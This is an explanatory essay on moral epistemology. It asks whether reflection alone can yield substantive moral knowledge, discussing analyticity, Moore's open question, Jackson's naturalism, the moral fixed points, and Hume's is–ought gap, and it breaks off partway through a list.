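# A Priori Reasoning in Ethics and Whether It Yields Substantive Knowledge

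## What it would be to know a moral truth a priori

Moral epistemology studies how anyone could know, or have good reason to believe, that an action is wrong or that a thing is good. One of its oldest disputes is about the role of experience. Some philosophers think that careful thought can establish at least some moral truths without observation, much as it establishes that 2 + 3 = 5. Chudnoff, in *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* (2026), calls this view a priorism. Its opponents, the moral empiricists, hold that moral justification ultimately rests on perceptual or emotional experience. Philosophers also disagree about how significant a priorism would be if it were true. Someone can grant that thought alone establishes some claims in ethics and still suspect that those claims are empty, reflecting only how people use words.

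In Chudnoff's example, you have promised to look after a friend's dog. The dog is unruly, you are fed up with it, and another friend offers you a long trip. If you go, you will neglect the dog and probably harm it, and it is clear to you that you ought to stay. An empiricist can trace your justification to the shame you feel when you imagine your friend coming home, or to the sight of the dog asleep and dependent on you. An a priorist thinks that at least part of the justification is independent of these experiences and comes from reasoning with general principles, such as a requirement to keep promises. Both sides can accept that you learned from experience that the dog exists and that you made a promise.

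### Experience as a teacher of concepts and experience as evidence

A priori justification is justification that does not rest on evidence from experience, beyond the experience needed to understand the claim. The exception is there because hardly anyone could understand anything without some experience. Justification that rests at least partly on evidence from experience is a posteriori, or empirical.

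A person can know something a priori even if she learned the concepts involved from experience, as long as she doesn't also need experience as evidence. Two sentences from the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* illustrate the difference: "all bachelors are unmarried" and "all bachelors are untidy". Children presumably learn the concept of marriage from the people around them, but someone who has the concept needs nothing more to see that all bachelors are unmarried. The same person may understand the word "untidy" and still have no reason to think that bachelors are untidy until she visits their homes or asks someone who has.

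According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori*, philosophers have no agreed definition of "experience", but the term must include memory and introspection and exclude the thinking by which people grasp arithmetic. If it covered only the five senses, memory, introspection and the testimony of other people would all become sources of a priori knowledge. So would echolocation, if humans had it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* points out. If it covered every conscious episode, nothing would be a priori, since suddenly seeing why a theorem holds is also a conscious episode. This vagueness causes more trouble in ethics than in mathematics, because a pang of guilt and a considered conviction that something is wrong can be hard to tell apart by introspection.

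The definition can be extended to cover proof. Anyone can understand Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than two, but understanding it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe it. On the standard view, a person can still know such a theorem a priori by deriving it from self-evident premises through self-evident steps. Here a self-evident claim is a truth that a person has justification for believing just by understanding it adequately.

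An argument that has both a priori and empirical premises usually counts as a posteriori. Suppose someone concludes that she ought to volunteer this weekend with Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. She may know by thought alone that one ought to help people in need when doing so takes little sacrifice, but she still has to find out what the charity does and whether it needs volunteers this weekend. So philosophers who think moral principles can be known a priori can still accept that most everyday moral knowledge is partly empirical, and many do.

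### Three distinctions that people run together

The distinction between a priori and empirical concerns how a person could gain justification for a claim. It is easy to confuse with the analytic–synthetic distinction, which concerns meaning, and the necessary–contingent distinction, which concerns what could have been otherwise.

An analytic claim is true, or knowable, through the meanings of its words or the content of its concepts alone. Kant's test was whether the concept of the subject contains the concept of the predicate, as "bachelor" contains "unmarried". Later philosophers, following Gottlob Frege, ask whether exchanging synonyms turns the sentence into a truth of logic, as replacing "vixens" with "female foxes" turns "all vixens are female" into "all female foxes are female". All other claims are synthetic, such as the claim that the sun is about 93 million miles from the earth.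 W. V. O. Quine doubted that anyone could clearly distinguish analytic from synthetic claims, but Casullo (2005), in *Knowledge, A Priori*, argues that a priori knowledge could exist even if Quine was right.

The analytic and the a priori are distinct, because people can learn analytic truths empirically. Someone may believe that a cube has six sides only because a reliable friend told him so. There are also candidates for synthetic a priori truth, such as the claim that nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. Nobody needs to check this, yet "not green" does not seem to be part of the definition of "red". Kant thought that there were many such truths and that the principles of morality were among them. Twentieth-century logical empiricists such as A. J. Ayer replied that all a priori knowledge is of analytic truths. Most of what follows in ethics depends on who was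 right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups "Happiness is an intrinsic good" and "It is wrong to punish the innocent" with the example about red and green.

A necessary truth holds in every possible world, meaning every way things could have been, while a contingent truth holds in the actual world but fails in some other. Kant took necessity as a mark of the a priori because observation can show that something is so but not that it has to be so. Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1972) separated necessity from the a priori with examples such as "water is H₂O". Speakers fix what "water" refers to by a description, roughly "whatever stuff actually fills the lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst". The description doesn't specify the stuff's chemical composition, which chemists had to discover. But given that the stuff is H₂O, a liquid with some other composition would not be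 water, even if it looked and tasted the same. So water is necessarily H₂O, though no one could have worked that out by thought alone. Soames (2006), in *The Philosophical Significance of The Kripkean Necessary Aposteriori*, counts it as an important advance to have separated metaphysical possibility (roughly, how things could have been) from epistemic possibility (roughly, what a person cannot rule out by thought alone).

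Kripke also gave an example of a contingent truth that can be known a priori. If people define "one metre" as the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain time, they can know without measuring that the stick is one metre long at that time, though it could have been shorter. Some philosophers dispute the example of water. They think the related necessary truth, that the basic elements of any kind of matter give its essence, is a priori, and that "water is H₂O" is a contingent finding.

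Casullo locates the gap in Kant's reasoning without relying on the example of water. Knowing that a claim is true is different from knowing that it is necessary. Thought may be the only way to show that a claim is necessary. By the same reasoning, only thought can show that "Kant is a philosopher" is contingent, since we learn this by conceiving of its falsehood. But it doesn't follow that we can know by thought alone that Kant was a philosopher. This matters for ethics because basic moral principles could turn out to be empirical even if, as many philosophers believe, they hold necessarily.

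### Justification that a person can lose or fail to use

Most philosophers now think that a priori justification is fallible, meaning that a person can have it for a false belief, though for a long time many treated it as certain. Kant, for example, may have had it for the claim that every event has a cause, which many physicists now reject because they think some subatomic events are random.

Most philosophers also think that a priori justification is defeasible, meaning that later evidence or argument can remove it. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone carefully adds up the figures on a tax return in her head and then gets a different sum from a calculator. The calculator's result overrides her a priori justification by giving her evidence that her sum is wrong. Evidence can also undercut a justification by casting doubt on its source, as when a mathematician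 who has just worked through a proof learns that he may be going mad. Further thought can defeat a justification too. A person might have a priori justification for believing that happiness is good in itself no matter how it came about, and then lose it on thinking of the happiness somebody takes in another's suffering.

Philip Kitcher and Hilary Putnam held a stricter view, on which no experience could defeat an a priori justification. Casullo argues against this. Suppose that a student could prove a theorem but learns it from a textbook instead. Textbooks contain mistakes, so a second textbook that denied the theorem could defeat her justification. Empirical evidence of that strength against the theorem is therefore possible, but the strict definition rules it out because she can know the theorem a priori. The definition thus implies that she cannot learn from a book what she could have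 proved for herself, which is absurd. If the weaker definition is right, an a priorist in ethics need not claim to be beyond correction. Findings about where moral beliefs come from might undermine an a priori moral belief without showing that its original justification was empirical.

Having a justification for believing something also differs from believing it because of that justification. Epistemologists call the first propositional justification and the second doxastic justification. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Vlad, who has excellent reasons to think that vampires do not exist, but believes he is safe from them only because he eats a lot of garlic. His belief has propositional but not doxastic justification, so he does not know that he is safe. Similarly, someone could be in a position to see by reflection that cruelty is wrong, yet believe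 it purely out of habit. A psychologist who showed that most people are like this would have shown something about how they hold their moral beliefs, but not whether a better basis was available to them.

### Whether there are moral truths to know

The question of whether anyone knows a moral truth a priori presupposes that moral judgements can be true and that some of them are. Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs, which are true or false. Expressivists deny this, at least in the first instance. On Ayer's early version, a person who calls lying wrong expresses an emotion, and the remark is no more true or false than "Yuck!" is. On Allan Gibbard's later version, thinking about what one ought to do is thinking about what to do, so a moral judgement is closer to a plan than to a description. J. L. Mackie's error theory, on the usual reading, is a form of cognitivism on which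 all moral judgements are false, because they presuppose objective demands on conduct that do not exist.

If Mackie was right, moral judgements are false, so nobody has any moral knowledge, a priori or otherwise. Expressivism is less of an obstacle, because Gibbard and Simon Blackburn want to keep the ordinary practice of calling moral judgements true or well supported, and they can ask whether reflection alone supports some of them. Chudnoff therefore thinks that the main controversies about a priorism do not depend much on whether moral judgements are beliefs, and treats cognitivism as a convenient default.

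### What "substantive" could mean

Critics who say that a priori ethics yields nothing substantive may mean that it yields only analytic truths. The usual example is "all murder is wrong". If "murder" means wrongful killing, few philosophers would deny that this is a priori, but few would consider it substantive.

The charge can also mean that a priori ethics yields nothing that can guide choice. A claim guides choice if, once the facts are known, it counts for or against something a person could do. "All murder is wrong" also gives little guidance, because a doctor who wonders whether to switch off a ventilator must settle whether doing so would be wrong before she can call it murder. Or the charge may be that practitioners of a priori ethics make no discoveries and only repeat what everyone already believed.

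These complaints are independent of one another. "Torturing children just for the fun of it is wrong" is plausibly synthetic and certainly rules something out, but everyone already knows it. The proof of Fermat's last theorem was a discovery, made after more than three centuries of failed attempts, yet the theorem is analytic if Frege was right that arithmetic follows from logic and definitions. So showing that all a priori truths are analytic would not show that thought alone discovers nothing. And even if moral philosophers never find anything new, their principles may still be useful to a person making a decision.

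Derek Parfit used the word more strictly, counting a moral claim as substantive only if it ascribes an irreducibly normative property, one that is not at bottom a natural property. It follows that moral naturalists, who think that moral properties are natural properties, cannot state any substantive moral truths. Peter Railton replied that a concept can work like a job description. The concept of heat picks out whatever melts solids, turns liquids into gases and causes certain sensations, and finding out what does this job is a substantive achievement. The concept of what one has most reason to do might have a job description too. Sepielli, reviewing *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a 2017 collection of essays on Parfit, takes the consensus to be that Parfit's criterion should be rejected, and agrees, though with some sympathy for the thought that a substantive truth should add something to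 the world instead of relabelling what was there. The criterion also has a practical drawback, because it settles by definition an argument with naturalists that the three plainer senses leave open.

### Five claims about wellbeing

"Human wellbeing is good" is a favourite example of a moral truth that needs no evidence. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, and people who call it good may have quite different things in mind. It helps to separate five claims:

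- Wellbeing is good for the one who has it.
- Everyone has some reason to promote anyone's wellbeing.
- Wellbeing is the only thing good in itself.
- Wellbeing consists in pleasure.
- Secure housing raises wellbeing.

The claim that wellbeing is good for the person who has it may be little more than a definition, since "wellbeing" and "what is good for a person" are nearly synonymous. The claim about reasons also involves other people. If a stranger's life can go well for the stranger, it does not obviously follow from the meaning of "wellbeing" that you have any reason to do anything about it.

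A single convincing counterexample, such as knowledge or fairness, would refute the claim that wellbeing is the only thing good in itself, and not merely good for what it leads to. Someone can therefore accept that everyone has a reason to promote wellbeing but reject this stronger claim.

"Wellbeing consists in pleasure" is a claim about what wellbeing is, and it leaves open whether anyone should promote it. Whether the claim is a priori depends partly on how one understands it. It might be an analysis of a concept, like the definition of a bachelor, or it might identify one thing with another, as "water is H₂O" does. In the second case, it could be necessary without being a priori.

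The claim about housing is a claim about cause and effect. As with the claim that bachelors are untidy, a person can understand every word of it and have no idea whether it is true. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who have secure housing with people who do not, and for that they need a measure of wellbeing. Which measure they should use depends on the claim about pleasure. If wellbeing consists in pleasure, they should record how people feel. If it consists in getting what one wants, a study that recorded only feelings could miss much of the benefit of a secure home.

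## Whether moral principles are true by definition

If moral principles followed from the meanings of moral words, we could easily explain how thought alone could establish them. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer held that this is the only way to explain a priori knowledge. Like David Hume, he divided genuine claims into those about relations between ideas and those about matters of fact. He put the claims of logic and pure mathematics in the first group, and thought experience can't refute them because they only reflect how people have decided to use symbols. He considered every other genuine claim an empirical hypothesis, and at best probable.

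Ayer supported this with a test of meaning. A sentence that is not analytic has literal meaning only if some possible observation would be relevant to whether it is true. "There are mountains on the far side of the moon" passed in 1936, although nobody could yet go there to look, because people knew what they would have to see. The assertion that there is a non-empirical world of values failed. Ayer attacked the meaning of such assertions because he realised that he could not defeat believers in this world by criticising how they had arrived at it. They would say that they had a faculty of intellectual intuition, and in any case a badly supported conclusion can still be true.

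This left no room in ethics for a principle that has content and that we can know by thought alone. A moral principle had to be either analytic, and so empty, or empirical. If it was neither, it stated no fact, which is why Ayer took moral judgements to express feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, he rejected synthetic a priori knowledge for the rest of his career. David Papineau has since posed a similar dilemma for philosophy as a whole.

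Ayer's test of meaning is hard to justify by its own standard. He holds that the claims of philosophy are analytic, so the test only reflects a decision to use "meaningful" in a certain way, and someone who believes in moral intuition can use the word differently. If the test is more than a decision about usage, some observation should count for or against it, and it is hard to think of one. But someone can give up the test and still hold that all a priori truths are analytic.

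### Quine's objection and Boghossian's reply

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) questioned whether anyone had explained what "analytic" means. He had no objection to "no unmarried man is married", which stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married". "No bachelor is married" is harder. Frege's test requires that it can be turned into a truth of logic, which is possible only if "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, so we still need to explain what makes them synonyms.

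Dictionaries don't explain what makes two expressions synonyms, because lexicographers report a sameness of meaning that already exists in people's usage. Quine then considers whether two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never turns a truth into a falsehood. In a simple language, expressions with different meanings can pass this test. If all and only creatures with hearts have kidneys, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass. Adding "necessarily" to the language blocks the swap, since a creature with a heart and no kidney is at least conceivable. But "necessarily" must then apply to all and only analytic truths, so we need to understand "analytic" before we can use "necessarily". Quine calls the argument not quite circular but "something like it".

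Speaks (2005), in *Quine on the analytic/synthetic distinction*, notes that the objection has two targets. One is Ayer's idea that definitions or conventions make sentences true. The other is the more modest idea that we know some sentences a priori because definitions turn them into others we already know a priori. Without a clear class of analytic truths, nobody can show that a moral principle is true by definition or dismiss it as merely analytic.

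Boghossian (2003), in *Epistemic Analyticity*, agrees with Quine that no sentence is true because of its meaning alone. "All bachelors are unmarried" is true because of what it means and because of the fact, however trivial, that bachelors are unmarried. But he keeps epistemic analyticity, the idea that grasping the meaning of some sentences can be enough to justify believing them. He thinks Quine's doubts about synonymy don't threaten this idea, because anyone who believes there are facts about what words mean must reject those doubts.

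Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence object that if the truth of a sentence depends on some independent fact, a person also needs justification for believing that the fact holds. Boghossian replies that justification does not generally require this. "This is water" is true partly because the stuff is H₂O, but a person can be justified in believing it without knowing any chemistry.

Understanding a sentence might justify believing it by way of synonyms. Someone who understands "all bachelors are unmarried" can replace "bachelors" with "unmarried men", arrive at a truth of logic and conclude that the original sentence is true. This takes logic for granted, and it doesn't work for sentences such as "if x is warmer than y, then y is not warmer than x", which no swap of synonyms turns into a truth of logic. For logic itself, Boghossian proposes a more direct connection between understanding and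 justification, which he calls constitutive. On his view, someone who was unwilling to infer "the street is wet" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the street is wet" would not have the concept *if*. Because having the concept requires being willing to reason in this way, we are entitled to do so, provided that the concept is not defective. A moral principle that worked like this would be one that people have to accept in order to think about right and wrong at all.

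### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore had argued in 1903 that no definition of "good" in natural terms could succeed. With pleasure as the example, the argument goes like this:

1. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "Is what is pleasant good?" would be as pointless as "Is what is pleasant pleasant?" to anyone who understood the words.
2. It is not pointless. People who understand both words can wonder about it.
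3. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
4. The same goes for every other natural expression that someone might put in place of "pleasant".
5. So goodness is not a natural property.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, since anyone who has thought about the pleasures of sadists has wondered about this question. Step 4 generalises from a few short definitions that nobody expects to work. Step 5 doesn't follow. "Is water H₂O?" was an open question too, even though water is H₂O, and the naturalists known as Cornell realists accept that moral words may have no natural synonyms while holding that moral properties are natural. So the argument is at best about concepts. That narrower conclusion is widely accepted. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, report that almost all philosophers deny that moral concepts are equivalent to natural ones, with Frank Jackson and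 Stephen Finlay as exceptions.

The exceptions have a good objection to premise 1. A correct analysis need not be obvious. If it had to be, it could never teach anything to someone who already understood the word. Before 1963, many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief. Most of these philosophers changed their minds after Edmund Gettier described a few imaginary cases, even though they had already understood the word "knowledge". So when a question feels open, that is some evidence, but not proof, that two expressions differ in meaning.

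Moore's test gives different results for different claims about wellbeing. It sounds odd to ask whether wellbeing is good for the person who has it, but not to ask whether everyone has some reason to promote a stranger's wellbeing, or whether wellbeing consists in pleasure. If the objection to premise 1 is right, these results make it likely, but not certain, that the last two claims are not true by definition.

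### What we learn by understanding "wrong"

Boghossian (2021), in *Normative Principles are Synthetic A Priori*, tries to save the sound part of Moore's argument by relying less on whether the question feels open and more on a link between moral judgement and motivation. Someone who sincerely judges that she ought to give up meat is normally moved, at least slightly, to do so. Someone who judges that eating meat lowers the total amount of pleasure in the world can be entirely unmoved without being confused. If moral judgements have this link by their nature and judgements in natural terms lack it, the two kinds of judgement are different, whether or not a correct analysis would be obvious.

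The repaired argument is only as strong as the link between moral judgement and motivation. Externalists about motivation deny this link because they think a person can know what she ought to do and have no motivation to do it. A defender might reply that moral judgement motivates people only insofar as they are rational. That is easier to believe, but it needs an account of rationality that doesn't assume the link it was meant to explain.

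If the repair works, it shows that "wrong" has no translation into natural terms, but a principle might still be epistemically analytic without being a translation. Boghossian distinguishes two ways it could be. On the constitutive model, accepting the principle is part of understanding it, as with *if*. On the basis model, a person can understand the principle without accepting it, but her understanding gives her adequate grounds for accepting it, though she may have to reflect to find them.

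The open question counts against the constitutive model because, if nobody could understand a moral principle without accepting it, nobody could understand one and sincerely wonder whether it was true. The open question doesn't count against the basis model, because a person can have good grounds for a principle without yet seeing that they support it. So Boghossian needs another argument to show that a principle such as "it is wrong to inflict extreme pain for amusement" is synthetic.

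That argument is about how much understanding a moral word could involve. Understanding "extreme pain" and "amusement" doesn't seem to involve any view about wrongness, so the justification would have to come from understanding "wrong". Perhaps understanding "wrong" is just grasping its role in guiding conduct, which is that a wrong act is one not to be done. In that case our understanding involves too little to support any view about pain. Or perhaps the word comes with a rule for applying it, and the rule covers cruelty. But we can then ask whether we should go on guiding our lives by a word with that rule. This is a moral question, and our understanding of the word can't settle it, because the question is whether to keep that understanding.

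Boghossian concludes that the principle is synthetic but that we are justified a priori in believing it, so he must accept a source of a priori justification other than understanding. Chudnoff explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this gives Boghossian a mixed theory of intuition. Sometimes an intuition only helps a person draw on what she understands, but in other cases, including basic moral principles, the intuition is itself her reason for the belief.

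Some will deny that our understanding of "wrong" must be either so thin or so easy to question. Robert Audi, for example, requires a good deal of reflection before he counts someone as adequately understanding a moral principle. Besides, whether "wrong" comes with a rule about cruelty is a question about how people understand a word. Chudnoff, drawing on Robert Cowan, thinks the answer should rest partly on empirical evidence, and that defenders of justification by understanding have so far offered little of it.

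### Jackson's definition by role

Jackson thinks that moral words do have natural definitions, and that philosophers have been looking for the wrong kind. He is an analytic naturalist. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains, moral claims are synonymous with natural claims and so refer to the same natural facts. But nobody should expect to define "wrong" on its own. People learn moral words together, rather as physics students learn "force" and "mass" together, and the way to define them is to start with the platitudes that connect them. Here are three:

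- Causing someone pain purely for fun is wrong.
- Unfair acts are wrong.
- People who believe that an act is wrong usually have some motivation to avoid it.

The platitude about pain leads from a natural description to a moral verdict. The one about fairness connects two moral words, and the one about motivation leads from moral belief to action. Now replace "wrong" with the variable *W* and "unfair" with *U*, and say that there are properties that fit:

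∃W ∃U [ ∀x(Fx → Wx) ∧ ∀x(Ux → Wx) ∧ M(W) ]

Here *Fx* means that *x* is an act of causing someone pain purely for fun, and *M(W)* means that people who believe an act has *W* usually have some motivation to avoid it. In words, there are two properties, *W* and *U*, such that causing pain purely for fun always has *W*, anything with *U* also has *W*, and believing that an act has *W* tends to discourage people from doing it. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. The sentence contains no moral words, only words for things like pain, belief and motivation. On this definition, an act is wrong if it has the property that fills the *W* place.

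Three platitudes are far too few, because many pairs of properties satisfy the sentence above. *U* could be almost anything, as long as every act that has it also has *W*. Jackson wants the whole network of platitudes, in the form that people would accept after long critical discussion, which he calls mature folk morality. Only then could one hope that a single set of properties fits. Moore's question may feel open because nobody can hold such a long definition in mind, and the discussion that would fix its contents isn't over.

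But it might never be over, or different communities might finish it in different places and have different definitions. Or no property might fit the mature network. Boghossian splits the theory of neutrinos into two claims. The first is that something behaves as the theory describes, which physicists had to find out. The second is that if anything behaves that way, neutrinos do. Having the concept requires accepting only the second claim. If "wrong" works like "neutrino", someone who understands the word can know a priori that if any property fits the network, causing pain for fun has that property, but she can't learn from the definition that any property fits.

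Jackson has a separate argument that wrongness is a natural property, or in his terms a descriptive one. It rests on supervenience, the principle that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. Suppose we had a complete non-moral description of every possible wrong act and its surroundings. Let *D* be the property of fitting at least one of these descriptions. Every wrong act has *D*, since it fits its own description. And every act that has *D* is wrong, because it matches some wrong act in all non-moral respects and so, by supervenience, can't differ from it morally. So "wrong" and "*D*" apply to the same acts in every possible world, and Jackson infers that they pick out a single property.

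Many philosophers doubt this last inference. In every possible world, a closed figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles. Yet having three sides seems to be a different property from having three angles, since sides are not angles. Jackson can reply that they are one property, which we think about in two ways. A non-naturalist will say that an act is wrong because of its non-moral features, and that it would be strange for a property to explain itself. I don't see how the triangle example could settle this, because Jackson and the non-naturalist already disagree about what a property is.

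Even if the argument succeeds, it does not help anyone find out which acts are wrong. To list the descriptions, a person would already have to know which acts belong on the list.

### Moral fixed points

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau are non-naturalists, but they think some moral principles are conceptual truths. In 2014 they proposed a list of these, which they called "moral fixed points". It includes the principles that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation, that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure, and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice. The wrongness is pro tanto, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it, and the principles are about beings like us in a world like ours. According to Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, a system of norms that left them out would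 not be a morality.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau find four marks of conceptual truth in the moral fixed points. The fixed points are necessary if they are true at all, and they set the boundaries of a subject. People who understand them are baffled when someone denies them, and anyone who knows them can know them a priori. On this view, the fixed points are true because of the nature of the concepts involved. For example, the concept *wrong* by its nature applies to recreational slaughter.

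Cuneo and Shafer-Landau avoid the word "analytic", which they reserve for sentences that are true because of what their words mean. On the broader definition, which also covers truths that hold because of the concepts involved, the fixed points would be analytic, and they could still guide choice. So if the proposal is right, Ayer was wrong to assume that analytic truths must be empty. But the proposal would settle little, because most of the fixed points forbid things that hardly anyone defends. The one about helping comes closest to the claim that everyone has some reason to promote anyone's wellbeing, but it is much weaker, since it covers only people in distress and help that requires almost no sacrifice.

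The proposal implies that anyone who rejects a fixed point suffers from some conceptual deficiency. Error theorists reject all of them because they think nothing is morally wrong. In *The Moral Fixed Points*, Ingram (2015) is sympathetic to non-naturalism but can't find the deficiency. Error theorists and non-naturalists agree about what moral concepts are like but disagree about whether anything in the world fits them. Error theorists would therefore have to be missing some implication of their own concepts, and someone would need to show that they are.

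Cuneo and Shafer-Landau object that it is bad method to reject something so evident because of controversial metaphysics. Ingram answers that philosophers do this routinely, as when they argue that time is unreal or that nobody has free will. A careful person might look for an acceptable account of moral facts, fail to find one and only then become an error theorist. Kyriacou (2017) replies in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency* that Ingram leaves the four marks unexplained.

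Evers and Streumer had already suggested how an error theorist could explain them. They compare the fixed points with "benevolence is rewarded by God". A Christian may think that a faith without this belief would not be Christianity. But the claim isn't a conceptual truth, because it isn't a conceptual truth that God exists. At most it is conceptually true that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. In the same way, it may be conceptually true that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. Error theorists can accept this, and they can also accept that the fixed points would be necessary if they were true, and a priori if anyone could know them. Perhaps the bafflement arises because error theory is emotionally hard to accept.

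"Unmarried men are bachelors" needs no such "if", because being an unmarried man is enough to be a bachelor. But Evers and Streumer think that for a recreational slaughter to be wrong, there must also be such a thing as wrongness. This seems to me the most damaging objection to the proposal, and it fits Boghossian's finding that understanding the word "neutrino" yields only a conditional.

### People with different concepts

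Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could insist that wrongness requires nothing in the world beyond acts such as slaughter. Evers and Streumer reply by imagining an anti-moralist. Instead of our concept *wrong*, she has the concept *wrong-anti*, which plays the same part in her life. She avoids what she judges to be wrong-anti and blames people who don't. For her, it is a conceptual truth that it is wrong-anti to stop people from committing recreational slaughter. If concepts and natural facts were enough to make true our principle that such slaughter is wrong, they would also be enough for hers. We can call her irrational, but she can call us irrational-anti. Most non-naturalists would say that wrongness really exists and wrongness-anti doesn't. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can't give that answer if they say that wrongness requires nothing beyond concepts and natural facts.

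In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed that the rules defining a concept can permit bad inferences. He invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules: from any sentence A you may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" you may infer B. So from "grass is green" you may infer "grass is green tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that, "the moon is made of cheese". By definition, a person has the concept only if she is willing to reason like this, but nobody is entitled to. Michael Dummett's example is closer to ethics. "Boche" is an abusive word for Germans, and its rules allow a speaker to infer "he is boche" from "he is German", and "he is cruel" from "he is boche". Racists have used concepts like this, but using them gave no justification for thinking that Germans are cruel.

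Boghossian argues that such concepts are defective because people can't have them without already believing that something falls under them. Where possible, he says, we should use a conditional version, as physicists do with "neutrino". The exceptions are a few basic logical concepts such as *if*, which we need to state any condition at all. *Wrong* is not one of these, so by his standard a concept of wrongness with the fixed points built in unconditionally would be defective. A conditional version would commit its users to nothing that an error theorist denies.

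David Killoren raised a more practical objection, that the fixed points give us no reason to care about morality. In *Moral Fixed Points, Rationality and the ‘Why Be Moral?’ Question*, Kyriacou (2019) answers that if there are fixed points, they necessarily matter to rational agents, and seem not to matter only when rational agency fails. But the anti-moralist has her own concept of rationality, so Kyriacou still needs a reason to prefer ours.

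Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, extends the problem to all factual claims about what we ought to do. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that there is another property, which he calls ought-twin, and we ought-twin not to kill the one. Someone could know both facts and still have to decide which to act on. Replying that she ought to do what she ought to do doesn't help, since she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do.

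Some realists hope to break the tie by arguing that "ought" picks out a more natural property, one that marks a deeper division in reality. Clarke-Doane replies with an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods and everything the first community calls tasty happens to contain the same chemical element. The first community's word picks out the more natural property, but nobody would conclude that its members have better taste.

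Clarke-Doane thinks that only non-cognitivists avoid this problem, because for them settling what one ought to do is the same as settling what to do. A cognitivist can doubt whether anything is left to ask once the questions about "ought" and "ought-twin" are both answered. Many people feel that something is left, but Moore also relied on a feeling that a question was open.

If the argument works, it works against moral knowledge from any source. Someone who had discovered by observation what people ought to do would face the same choice between "ought" and its twin, so a moral empiricist can't use the argument against a priorism alone. The argument is most damaging to the view that moral principles are true by definition, because on that view everything depends on which concepts a person happens to have. Someone who thinks the principles are synthetic can at least say that there is something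 for the concepts to get right.

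## Whether moral justification must begin with something a priori

A priorists also have an argument by elimination that does not depend on the meanings of moral words. Suppose someone believes she ought to stay home with her friend's dog because she promised to. If you ask why promises matter, she may say that breaking them lets people down and that one ought not to let people down. You can then ask what justifies that belief. According to the argument, if the questions ever end, they end at a moral belief that needs no support from other beliefs, and only reflection could justify such a belief.

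A. C. Ewing gave a short version of this argument in *Ethics* (1953), following a line of British moral philosophers that goes back to Henry Sidgwick. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chudnoff spells it out roughly as follows:

1. If any beliefs are justified, some are justified immediately, meaning without support from other beliefs, and the rest depend on these.
2. Non-moral beliefs on their own never justify a moral belief.
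3. So if any moral beliefs are justified, some are justified immediately.
4. Only an intuition can justify a moral belief immediately.
5. Intuition is an a priori source of justification.
6. So if we have any justified moral beliefs, at least some of them have a priori justification.

An intuition here is a state in which a claim seems true on reflection. It differs from a belief because a claim can still seem true to someone who knows it is false. Since an intuition is a conscious episode, premise 5 holds only if intuitions don't count as experience in the sense that matters for a priori justification.

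The conclusion is conditional, so a moral sceptic can accept it. *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* (Sparks, 2019) sets out a sceptical version of the argument. Sceptics add the premise that neither experience nor reflection can justify a moral belief immediately, and conclude that no moral belief is justified. Everyone else must either accept that some moral beliefs are justified a priori or find a false premise.

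### From "is" to "ought"

The usual support for premise 2 is a passage in Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume complained that writers on morality begin with God or with observations about human affairs and then, without warning, move to sentences containing "ought". He thought "ought" expressed something new, and that these writers should explain how it could follow from claims of an entirely different kind, an inference that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". Scholars disagree about whether he meant to rule out such inferences or only to demand an explanation. The term "Hume's law" now refers to the view that nobody can infer an "ought" from an "is".

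One way to make the law precise is to say that non-moral claims never logically entail a moral claim. (This needs an exception for trivial cases, since contradictory premises entail everything.) In 1960 Prior, the inventor of "tonk", published a dilemma for this version. Let *P* be "I promised to look after the dog" and *O* be "I ought to look after the dog". Then both of these arguments are valid:

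- *P*; therefore *P* or *O*.
- *P* or *O*; not *P*; therefore *O*.

Some non-moral claims entail a moral one, whether or not "*P* or *O*" is a moral claim. If it is, the first argument leads from a non-moral premise to a moral conclusion. If it isn't, the second argument leads from non-moral premises to a moral conclusion, because its other premise, "I did not promise", isn't a moral claim either.

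Charles Pigden and Gerhard Schurz reply that a claim is moral only relative to an argument, so "*P* or *O*" can be moral in one of these arguments and not in the other. Brown rejects this reply, arguing that if being moral is a property of sentences, Prior has refuted at least one reading of the law. Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, show that the same kind of counterexample works against principles unrelated to ethics. Claims about particular swans shouldn't entail a claim about all swans, yet "this swan is white" entails "this swan is white or all swans are white". They give a uniform treatment of all such barriers that avoids the counterexamples. Russell (2021), in *How to prove Hume’s Law*, proves a precise version of the law as one case of a general theorem.

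So there is a true logical principle close to what Hume said. But premise 2 is about justification, and Prior's arguments could hardly justify anyone in believing that she ought to look after the dog. If she believes "*P* or *O*" only because she promised, then learning that she didn't promise takes away her reason for believing it, and she can't go on to infer *O*. Chudnoff separates four claims that people make when they say that ethics is autonomous:

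- **Logical autonomy:** non-moral claims never logically entail a moral claim.
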